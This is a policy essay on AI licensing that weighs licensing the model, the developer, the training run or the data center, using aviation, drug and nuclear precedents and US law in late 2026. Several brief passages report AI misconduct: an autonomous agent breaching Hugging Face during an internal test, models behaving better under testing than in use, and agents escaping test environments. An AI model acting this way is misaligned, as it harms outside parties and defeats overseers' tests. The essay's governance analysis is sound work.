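# What an AI License Should Attach To: the Model, the Developer, the Training Run or the Data Center

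## What a license is and what it can attach to

Licensing is one way a government can control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A license is a regulator's conditional permission for a named holder to do something the law otherwise forbids. Sanger (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that Boeing cannot certify its own planes and pharmaceutical companies cannot approve their own drugs. Proposals to extend this kind of control to AI mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

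A licensing law has to specify its license object, meaning what the license attaches to. Four candidates come up repeatedly in the debate: the model, the company that develops it, a single training run, and the data center where the computing takes place. The choice determines who has to apply, which later changes need new approval, and what has to stop if the regulator withdraws the license.

### License, registration, reporting duty and halt power

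A license has force because the activity is illegal without one. If the regulator is unsure or slow to decide, the applicant cannot proceed. After granting the license, the regulator keeps control through the license's conditions and can suspend the license temporarily or revoke it permanently.

Registration puts a name and some facts on an official list. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, two policy researchers who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, compared it to the duty of corporations to register in the states where they do business. In the scheme they outlined, nobody could legally use, sell or buy an unregistered model, and developers would disclose facts about computing, data, design, test results and security. That comes close to a license, but a registrar checks whether the filing is complete, whereas a licensing authority judges whether the activity should go ahead and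 may refuse.

Toner and Fist thought a registry was immediately feasible but listed licenses to train frontier systems among the ideas that would be hard to implement. Their reasons included immature risk management practices, weak agency capacity, and the danger that a heavy burden would drive developers to build systems outside the rules. The first two reasons describe 2023 and may have weakened since. The third applies to any license whose scope depends on a definition that engineers can design around.

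A reporting duty obliges a company to tell the government or the public about its plans, tests or accidents, without requiring it to get permission. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws of roughly this kind, which center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, combines several of these instruments. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, sets out its tiers:

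- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would owe transparency reports and incident reports.
- A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- At $5 billion and $10 billion, a tier of roughly five companies, the developer would also retain an independent verification organization for continuing assessment.

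Under the July version of the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verification organizations that act as auditors but would only receive registrations from developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026).

A halt power is the authority to order a stop to something that was lawful until the order arrived. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A license applicant must wait for approval, whereas a company subject to a halt power may carry on until the agency orders it to stop. The agency therefore has to notice the danger in time and justify its order, usually knowing less about the system than the company does.

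### How developers make and run a frontier model

The work starts in a data center, a building full of specialized chips with the power, cooling and networking to run them as one machine. Frontier training needs tightly connected clusters of leading-edge chips, and when Toner and Fist wrote, a few companies ran the data centers that housed them. A developer may rent this capacity, so the firm that trains a model may not own the data center.

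In pretraining, the developer runs very large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, step by step, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is roughly the number of chips times the operations each one performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 50,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second together perform 5 × 10^19 per second, and they reach 10^26 operations in two million seconds, or about 23 days.

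Legislators like training compute as a measure because it tracks capability fairly well and, as Toner and Fist noted, is relatively easy to define and verify. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and the FRONTIER Act starts at 10^26.

Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training improves it with example answers, ratings from people or other models, and practice on tasks that a program can grade. Developers can repeat post-training many times, including after release. For licensing purposes, a training run is any computation that produces or changes a model's weights, from pretraining to the latest round of post-training.

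The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model to get outputs, a process called inference. A copy of the file works as well as the original.

Before a model is released, the developer's staff test it and use it to write code and do research. This internal deployment can do damage outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the press accounts that Broadband Breakfast drew on, the breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. A license that applied only at release would not have covered that model.

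A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests over the internet, in which case it can cut off any customer. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, but it cannot recall the copies.

### The four options

Each license object borrows from an older field of regulation.

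- A model license is approval of one particular model, which the developer needs before it may release the model or, in stricter versions, before it may use the model internally. The precedent is the type certificate, an aviation regulator's approval of an aircraft design as distinct from any one aircraft.
- A developer license is approval of a company as fit to build and run frontier models, and the company can then produce one model after another under the same permission. Airlines hold operator certificates on this principle.
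- A training-run permit allows one computation, which the developer describes in advance, and it expires when the run ends. The parallel is a permit for a single activity, such as one clinical trial.
- A data center license belongs to the operator of a site, and its conditions govern the computing that happens there. Nuclear plants work like this: a regulator grants a construction permit to build the reactor and then an operating license, which allows a named holder to run that particular reactor.

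Suppose a developer is selling two models and training a third in a rented data center, and the regulator finds a dangerous fault in one of the models on sale. Withdrawing that model's license takes it off the market and affects nothing else. Withdrawing the developer's license stops all three models, along with whatever customers have built on the sound one. If only the training run is licensed, withdrawing that license stops work on the third model but leaves the faulty one on sale. If only the data center is licensed, withdrawing its license shuts out unrelated tenants, while the faulty model may keep running elsewhere.

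Whether a change needs fresh approval also depends on what is licensed. Post-training alters the weights, so under a model license somebody has to decide whether the result is still the approved model. Under a developer license, post-training is part of the ordinary business that the license already covers. A permit system for training runs would cover post-training only if the threshold were low enough to include runs much smaller than pretraining.

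One American proposal leaves unclear who would have to apply for a license. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license companies on the model of national banks, with reapproval every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. The framework does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), so it is unclear which chip makers, cloud providers or software firms would need a charter.

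Model licenses have a similar problem with the word "frontier". Toner and Fist distinguished two meanings. If it means the current cutting edge, today's model drops out of the licensing system as better ones appear. If it means any model above a fixed level of risk, the system covers more models every year, including many far behind the state of the art. They preferred the moving definition, but their main aim was to help the government see new developments. A licensing authority concerned with what a model can do has more reason to choose the fixed one, since an old model does not become safer when better ones appear.

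### United States law in December 2026

No federal law requires a license to train, run or release an AI model. Lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore said in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) that no single comprehensive federal statute governs AI. Data centers already need many permissions. Sanger observed that OpenAI and Anthropic must get more government approvals to build a data center than to create the models it will help train. But the debate over data centers is largely about resources. The data center bills discussed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) deal with energy, water, emissions and who pays for them.

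The main federal document on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under its third section, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

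The disclaimer applies only to "this section" of the order, although *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes it as covering the whole order. The disclaimer tells officials how to read that section and bans nothing. The order's fifth section preserves whatever authority agencies hold under other laws, and no executive order could stop Congress from passing a licensing statute.

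In May the White House canceled the signing of a draft nearly identical to the June order after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it overnight, as Lennett (2026) recounted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the May draft already had the same no-licensing disclaimer as the June order. The main change was to the review window, which shrank from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), relying on one unnamed source, credits the disclaimer to Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council.

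In practice, the administration has gone further than the text of the voluntary order. By July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions this step as an alternative to the order for Congress to weigh. The same month, two unnamed people told CNBC that officials were dictating which companies could have the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

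By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) was treating the arrangement as licensing in all but name, although the government had not published its framework and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. "De facto" fairly describes the effect on a developer who is afraid to release a model without Washington's approval. But the arrangement lacks much of what defines a license, since there is no statutory prohibition and there are no published conditions. Legally, it looks more like an improvised halt power.

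On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord promises internal controls and outside audits but creates no legal duty, penalty or government certification, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Executive Order 14434, also issued on September 29, tells agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" but does not change the scope of existing law, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

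Of the pending bills and drafts, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, is the closest to a true license. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, even stronger. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, and it would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim, Irwin and Ford rate a revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

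AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on which of these ideas could become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. If he vetoed a licensing bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

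## Licensing the model, as aviation certifies an aircraft design

A model license would approve one set of weights, roughly as a type certificate approves one aircraft design. The type certificate is the first of three approvals an airliner needs, and an AI regulator that copied it would have to do without most of what the other two provide.

### Three certificates for one aircraft

eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* reproduces the federal rules for certifying an aircraft design. A manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, submitting drawings, specifications, materials, manufacturing processes and the limits that keep the aircraft airworthy in service. It must also submit test reports and calculations, then flight-test the aircraft. The minimum is 300 hours for aircraft with turbine engines of a kind new to certified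 aircraft and 150 hours for most other aircraft. The manufacturer may not change the aircraft between showing that it complies and presenting it to the FAA for testing. If a feature is so unusual that existing standards do not cover it, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The type certificate covers operating limitations as well as the design, and it stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it.

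The manufacturer normally also needs a production certificate within six months of getting the type certificate. To make sure every aircraft matches the approved design, the FAA examines the factory's quality system, including how it controls suppliers, inspects parts and flight-tests each aircraft.

The owner of each aircraft then applies for an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it conforms to the design and is in a condition for safe operation. An aircraft from a factory with a production certificate gets one without further proof, although the FAA may inspect it. The airworthiness certificate passes to the next owner when the aircraft is sold, and lapses if nobody maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

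A company that wants to fly a prototype aircraft for research also needs an experimental certificate. The certificate lasts at most three years before it must be renewed.

### What an AI license could copy

Of these, the type certificate carries over best. The weights take the place of the design, and tests of what the model can do take the place of test flights. The ban on altering the aircraft before the FAA's tests would be easy to enforce for a model. Comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if any part of a file changes, would show whether the developer released exactly the weights the regulator tested.

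However, weights describe a model less well than drawings describe an aircraft. An engineer can work out from drawings which part carries which load. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contrasts AI models with an aircraft's autopilot software, whose failures people can trace to human-written code. Nobody can yet trace a model's behavior to its weights in that way, so an AI regulator would have to rely on testing the finished product far more than the FAA does.

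The production certificate has almost no counterpart for AI models, because aircraft factories make mistakes but copying a file produces an identical file. The remaining danger is that a developer could get approval for one version and serve its customers a cheaper one. A regulator would need some check on the developer's servers to catch that.

Model weights do not wear out, so copies of a model have little need for the inspections behind an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. But because every aircraft needs its own certificate, the FAA knows which aircraft exist and who owns them. A model license would not give a regulator a similar list of copies, which matters a great deal once the weights have left the developer's control.

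An AI version of aviation's experimental certificate could serve as a temporary permit for internal deployment. It would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

A type certificate alone does not let anyone carry passengers. Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, by contrast, approval of the model would be the last federal decision before the public could use it, so any limits on how people use the model would have to go into that approval.

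### The case for approving the model

Two models from the same company can have very different capabilities, even if the same staff trained them in the same data center under the same safety procedures. For example, only one of them may be able to break into a bank's network. The model is also what a customer rents and what a thief would steal. If the hazard lies in a particular model's capabilities, the regulator should examine that model.

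A model license also lets officials test a model before deciding whether to approve it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes that regulators can generally measure capabilities only after training, whereas developers can estimate training compute beforehand. An official who approves a training run in advance therefore has to rely on compute, which is a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk.

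One approval also serves everybody who builds on the model. Hadfield compares general-purpose models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that use it. The alternative is to make each business that uses a model prove that its own product is safe. Hospitals, banks and other businesses would then repeat much the same tests, and most would do them worse than the developer. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that these businesses tend to have less expertise and money than the developer, and less access to confidential information about the model.

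Hadfield proposes only registration, but her way of enforcing it would work just as well for a license. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using a model without checking that its registration was valid, and they might have to check each time their software sent the model a request. Foreign developers would then have to comply to sell in the country, and the government would not have to find every violator itself.

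Finally, an approval requirement changes what developers do before the regulator decides anything. Carpenter and Ezell explain that firms run more tests when they have to satisfy someone whose standards are higher than their own. Most of the drug industry's profit comes from new products, so even a successful company has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. This incentive should be stronger for frontier AI developers, because they replace their models much faster than drug companies replace drugs.

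### Carpenter and Ezell on drug-style approval

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Drug regulation is the leading example. A company tests a drug on animals and then on people in successive trials, submits the data, and waits for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to allow sales. After approval, the agency can demand further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

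They argue that this depends on conditions that the drug industry meets and frontier AI may not. The product is clearly defined, and its makers are known. Testers have a good idea of what can go wrong, such as liver damage. The regulator can see that tests are taking place, and it is hard to develop and sell a drug in secret. The firms are also few enough to supervise, and doctors and insurers help keep unapproved products out of use.

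Carpenter and Ezell also question whether a model is as well defined a product as a drug. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Customers, however, change a model when they fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own examples, or embed it in scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives it tools and breaks its work into steps. Either can alter the risk. If one version causes an accident, the regulator needs to know which other versions the lesson applies to, and vague boundaries between products make that hard to determine. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that the drug as a regulated unit is partly a creation of law, through categories such as "Investigational New Drug". Congress could create a comparable category for models.

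Unlike a drug that fails its trials and is never sold, an unreleased model could still do harm if somebody stole it and ran it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval before they start a large training run, do some kinds of post-training, or operate a large data center. A model license that also covers internal use would partly address this risk, because the developer would need permission as soon as it had a dangerous model to protect.

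They are most skeptical about testing. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, tends to find the dangers people have already imagined, and a model may behave better during tests than in use. Even drug companies do not always finish the studies they promise. By 2013, they had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies on drugs the FDA approved in 2008.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval might not exist yet, but they explicitly do not claim that effective approval is impossible. They consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles. They do not include the difficulty of defining the product among these, though it gets much attention in the debate.

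Companies that rent out computing power could help with enforcement by noticing large training runs, but assessing catastrophic risk looks harder. Drug approval and aircraft certification offer little guidance here. Drug regulators do not fully understand how a body will react, but they have large trials and known warning signs. Aviation regulators test only a few prototypes, but they understand the engineering. An AI regulator can run a model on a test a hundred thousand times and still not know whether the test predicts a disaster.

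Their historical point favors starting anyway, perhaps with something lighter. The American drug law of 1906 allowed the government to inspect and remove medicines but not to approve them in advance. The government began reviewing medicines before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. They concede that if the worst harms from AI came early, there might be no chance to learn from them.

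### When a changed model counts as a new one

Developers often alter their models, so a model license needs a rule for when the holder must return to the regulator, and aviation has had such a rule for decades. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. The FAA can accept a method for handling minor changes and see the data later. Every other change is major, and the applicant must show that the altered aircraft still complies. The applicant needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat substantially the whole investigation.

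Companies that do not hold the type certificate can also modify the aircraft. For a major change that does not require a new type certificate, they apply for a supplemental type certificate, which consists of the original certificate plus the FAA's approval of the change. The modifier has to prove only that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules. An AI version would let a hospital software company fine-tune a licensed model and be responsible only for the fine-tuning.

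The hardest part of the system is handling changes to old designs. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) calls the rules for this the "Changed Product Rule". In general, a change has to meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for it, but a change that is not "significant" can often meet older ones. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with earlier ones, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the test by dividing a redesign into small steps.

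The FAA adopted that approach because manufacturers were producing fewer entirely new designs and more repeated modifications of old ones, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). What counts as a new design is still disputed. The Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, was an amended version of a much older type. In April 2024 the FAA chartered the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee to consider, among other things, when a change should require a new type certificate, and the committee's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026) continues that work. An AI regulator should therefore not expect one definition to settle permanently what counts as a new model.

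Four kinds of change cause most of the trouble for AI:

- **Fine-tuning.** The weights change only slightly, but the effect on behavior can be wide. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code, and it began advising people to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse by hiring a hitman.
- **Compression.** A developer can round off the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one. Rounding usually keeps most of the original's ability. The imitation is a separate model with its own weights, and it may have used too little compute to cross any legal threshold.
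- **Later checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights during training. After months of further post-training, a product may have the same name as before and much greater ability.
- **New tools or longer reasoning.** A developer can connect an unchanged model to a web browser or a programming environment, or let it work on a problem for hours instead of seconds. The file is identical to the one the regulator approved, but the system can do more.

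Laws and bills have mostly used compute to decide when a modified model should be regulated as a new one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model itself if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use a share of the original training compute instead of a fixed amount. As an indicative test, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider with its own legal duties if the modification takes more than a third of that compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to the Californian figure.

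Either test is easy to apply and would catch a company that nearly rebuilt a model and called it an update. But a fine-tune like the one in Hadfield's example might use far less than one percent of the original compute, and connecting the model to new tools uses none.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), defines an AI model as the "set of parameter values or weights" behind a particular mathematical function. Read literally, that makes every checkpoint and every rounded copy a different model. But the draft's definition of a frontier model counts the compute from the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to "such model", which implies that it remains the same model when its weights change. The second reading is more useful because it adds up compute over time, so a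 developer could not stay below the 10^26 threshold by dividing the work into several runs.

The draft deals with tools through a separate term, "substantial modification". This is a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must publish a report on the model before or when it deploys the modified version. The rule can therefore apply even when the weights have not changed, which no compute test can do.

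| Change | Weights change? | Caught by a test based on compute? | Caught by the draft's deployment test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune | Yes | No | Only if deployment changes significantly |
| Rounding of the weights | Yes | No | Only if deployment changes significantly |
| Checkpoint after heavy post-training | Yes | Yes, if the added compute is large enough | Probably, if it brings new features |
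| New tools or longer reasoning | No | No | Yes, if the change calls for a risk assessment |

The draft has a serious flaw as the basis for a license, because it asks large developers to describe their own process for deciding whether a modification is substantial. That may be tolerable when the consequence is a published report, but under a license the holder would be deciding whether it needed permission. Aviation's treatment of minor changes is a better pattern, because the manufacturer must use a method that the FAA accepts.

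American chemicals law has a much stricter rule. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country. Anything not on the list is "new" and needs permission. A regulator could apply the same rule to models by listing hashes of their weights. Developers would then need permission for every weekly update, but not for giving a model new tools, which doesn't change its weights.

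The most useful test to borrow from aviation is whether a change breaks the assumptions behind the original certification. A model license could record what the regulator assumed when it approved the model: which weights, which tools, how much computing per task, and which dangerous abilities the tests did not find. Any change that broke one of them would need fresh approval, and the hash would only show whether the weights had changed. The regulator would then judge a rounded copy of the weights, or a model given new tools, by the effects of the change.

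Someone who changes a certified aircraft generally does not have to retest the parts that the change does not affect. New seats, for example, do not weaken the wing. This rule does not carry over to AI models, because the insecure-code experiment suggests that nobody can be sure a change to a model's weights will leave the rest of its behavior unaffected. A developer would have to repeat all the safety tests after any such change. This would be less of a burden than flying an aircraft for another 150 hours, since many of the tests can run automatically, but tests that depend on human experts would still be slow.

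### Whether safety belongs to the system around the model

Some critics would say that licensing the model focuses on the wrong thing. The same weights can be fairly harmless in a customer-service chatbot with filters that block dangerous requests, but dangerous in the hands of a hacker with good tools. Carpenter and Ezell make part of this argument, noting that if the businesses that deploy a model add their own monitoring and safeguards, regulators may want to approve what those businesses do, in addition to or instead of what the developer does.

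President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, covered models that had dangerous abilities or could easily be modified to have them, even if the developer supplied them with technical safeguards. That is a sensible way to decide which models need a license. Safeguards can fail, and users can sometimes remove them, so the tests should include the model without its filters. Even these tests will not find everything the model could do, because better scaffolding or a longer reasoning time may reveal abilities that testers did not find a year earlier.

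Supporters usually reply to the critics that a license can have conditions. A type certificate already includes operating limitations along with the design. A model license could likewise forbid certain tools, require monitoring for misuse, cap the computing power available for one task, or restrict some abilities to customers whose identity the developer has checked. The license would attach to the weights, but its conditions would cover the surrounding system.

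This reply is largely convincing where the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer controls the filters, can see the requests and can cut off a customer, so the regulator has one party to hold responsible. The reply is weaker where a customer supplies the tools, because the developer may see only a stream of requests and have no way of knowing that they come from a program attacking a power company. If the weights are public, the conditions bind the developer but not the people who build systems with the weights.

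Even in the favorable case, the conditions of a model license end up regulating the company's conduct. The company monitors misuse, checks customers, guards the weights and reports accidents as part of its daily operations, across all its models. Aviation places the equivalent duties on the airline, which needs its own certificate, rather than in the approval of an aircraft design.

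## Licensing the developer, as aviation certifies an airline

Airline regulation best shows what a developer license might involve. An airline holds one certificate no matter how many aircraft it flies, and to get it the company must satisfy officials about its managers, finances, procedures and past conduct.

### What an airline has to prove

According to the Department of Transportation's *U.S. Air Carriers*, an American airline needs both economic authority from the Office of the Secretary of Transportation and safety authority from the FAA.

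Before granting economic authority, officials check whether the managers have enough business and aviation experience for the kind of airline they propose. They check whether the company understands its startup costs and can raise the money, and a third party must confirm the funding before the authority takes effect. They also check whether the company, its owners or its managers have a history of safety violations or consumer fraud. U.S. citizens must control the airline and hold at least 75 percent of the voting interest.

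An airline can lose its authority because of its managers' conduct alone. In *Boston-Maine Airways Corp. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the department's reasons for revoking an airline's certificate. The airline's managers knew, or should have known, that the department had a misleading picture of the company's finances. The judges agreed that this showed a lack of competence and willingness to comply, so they did not need to decide whether the airline was short of money.

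Before certifying an airline, the FAA checks whether the company is properly equipped and able to operate safely. Under eCFR's *Part 119*, a large airline must have qualified people working full-time as director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector, or in equivalent posts. It also needs a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards, and must carry out proving tests under the rules that would apply if it were already certified. The FAA may reject an applicant if a key manager or owner materially contributed to another airline's loss of its certificate. After certification, inspectors may visit at any time or place, and an airline that withholds records risks suspension.

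The certificate lists little more than the airline's name, base and number. Separate operations specifications set out the airline's authorizations and limits on matters such as routes, airports and maintenance intervals. For a scheduled airline, they also list every aircraft by type, registration and serial number, and the airline may not fly any aircraft that isn't listed. Each aircraft still needs an approved design and its own airworthiness certificate. An AI law that licensed only developers would therefore leave out the product approval that aviation also requires.

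Officials keep checking after the airline starts flying. The airline must promptly tell the Department of Transportation about a change of ownership, a major change in management or a big expansion. It cannot transfer its certificate without the department's approval. If it does not begin service within a year, its authority to operate lapses.

### Reactor licenses name a holder and a plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluates both the plant and the company that will run it when it licenses an American reactor. According to the NRC's *§ 50.40 Common standards*, the commission considers the equipment, processes and operating procedures, and whether the applicant is technically and financially qualified. A company's license for one plant does not let it start up another, even if it runs the first well, and the company cannot sell a plant and its license to just any buyer.

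eCFR's *§ 50.80 Transfer of licenses* requires the commission's written consent for any transfer, including an indirect one in which control of the license changes hands. The proposed holder has to supply the same kind of information about its technical and financial qualifications as a first-time applicant. The question comes up often, because utilities merge and reorganize. The NRC has reviewed more than 115 transfer applications since it approved the sale of Three Mile Island Unit 1 in 1999, according to the NRC's *Reactor License Transfers*.

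People who work the controls of a reactor need licenses of their own. Under eCFR's *Part 55*, an applicant must have a medical examination and pass a written examination and an operating test. The applicant must first have made at least five significant control changes that affect the reactor's power or its chain reaction, either at the plant or on a simulator of it. The employer has to request the tests and certify the applicant's training. Senior operators must also show that they can direct the others competently. Trainees may handle the controls under supervision without a license.

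Newer reactors may not all follow this pattern. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, reports that in March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, a voluntary alternative route to a license. Under Part 53, a "generally licensed reactor operator" works under a license that covers a class of people without individual applications. eCFR's *§ 53.760 Operator licensing* limits the individual examinations to one class of plant, broadly those that depend on human action to control an accident. The older rules may change too. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July the NRC proposed rewriting much of its licensing system, and that its chairman hoped to have a final rule before the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027.

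### What a developer license would examine

Much of this carries over to AI. A regulator could require a developer to name the people in charge of security, safety testing and training, and could reject anyone who had helped cause another company to lose its license. It could examine how the developer protects its weights, what tests it runs before internal deployment and who can stop a training run. It could also require the equivalent of proving tests, such as a drill in which outsiders try to steal the weights or an AI agent tries to get out of its test environment. In reviewing the company's compliance record, it would check whether the company had kept the promises in its published safety framework.

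Licensing individuals could reduce the risk from insiders. Only a small number of a developer's employees need to be able to copy the weights or switch off monitoring, and a law could require each of them to hold a license. The NRC can test a reactor operator on known procedures for a particular plant, but nobody has settled what a comparable exam for AI engineers should cover. Requiring a background check and basic security training would be more realistic for now.

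The financial test is the weakest part of the analogy. It assumes that a company short of money will spend less on safety, which is plausible for both airlines and AI developers. However, the NRC's *Financial Qualifications for Reactor*, a staff paper about changing the agency's financial rules, reports no identified direct correlation between the initial financial review and later safe operation. The NRC already exempts electric utilities from the test when they apply for operating licenses. An AI regulator would have a better reason to examine a developer's finances, which is that creditors would want to sell the model weights in a bankruptcy.

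### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers as companies, but they take no stance on licensing. The requirements they mention range from public disclosure to nuclear-style oversight, with site-specific operating licenses and continuous inspections. They endorse none of these and say they may disagree with each other about the details. Their argument is about whom the law should cover, so supporters of a developer license need further arguments for requiring permission.

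Their first premise is that some dangers come from a developer's conduct and would not show up in any test of a model. A developer could fail to protect an algorithmic secret, such as a better training method, and a foreign adversary could steal it and use it to build powerful models. The developer could also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to guard against sabotage.

Other dangers come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that has a very capable autonomous agent without access to secret data about biological weapons, and a much weaker model with access. Each might be acceptable alone, but they could be dangerous together. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took too little compute to reach a legal threshold. These dangers are a weaker reason to license the developer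 than theft and sabotage are, because a model license could set conditions on what the developer connects the model to. But the regulator would have to foresee the dangerous combination, whereas a company license would let it inspect everything the developer has.

The next premise is that companies and their spending change more slowly than AI techniques. California's SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. OpenAI then released o1, which did better largely because it reasoned at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. Although o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below California's threshold. Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others soon adopted the same approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect disputes over how to count training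 compute. They think legislators will find it easier to track which companies spend huge sums on AI research than which technique matters most in a given year.

The premise is probably true, but dollar thresholds go out of date too. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested a threshold of $1 billion a year and counted five to ten American firms at the frontier. By 2026, the spending threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier averaged about $3.3 billion a year. A legislature can at least update a dollar figure without understanding a new training method.

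Their third premise is that finance is a better parallel for AI than medicine is. Drug development takes years and changes little from one year to the next, so the law can examine each drug. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the company does after it leaves the factory. Financial services are continuous, and a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system resembles the bank. Attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards, or plant malicious instructions in web pages it reads, so its safety depends on what the developer does every day.

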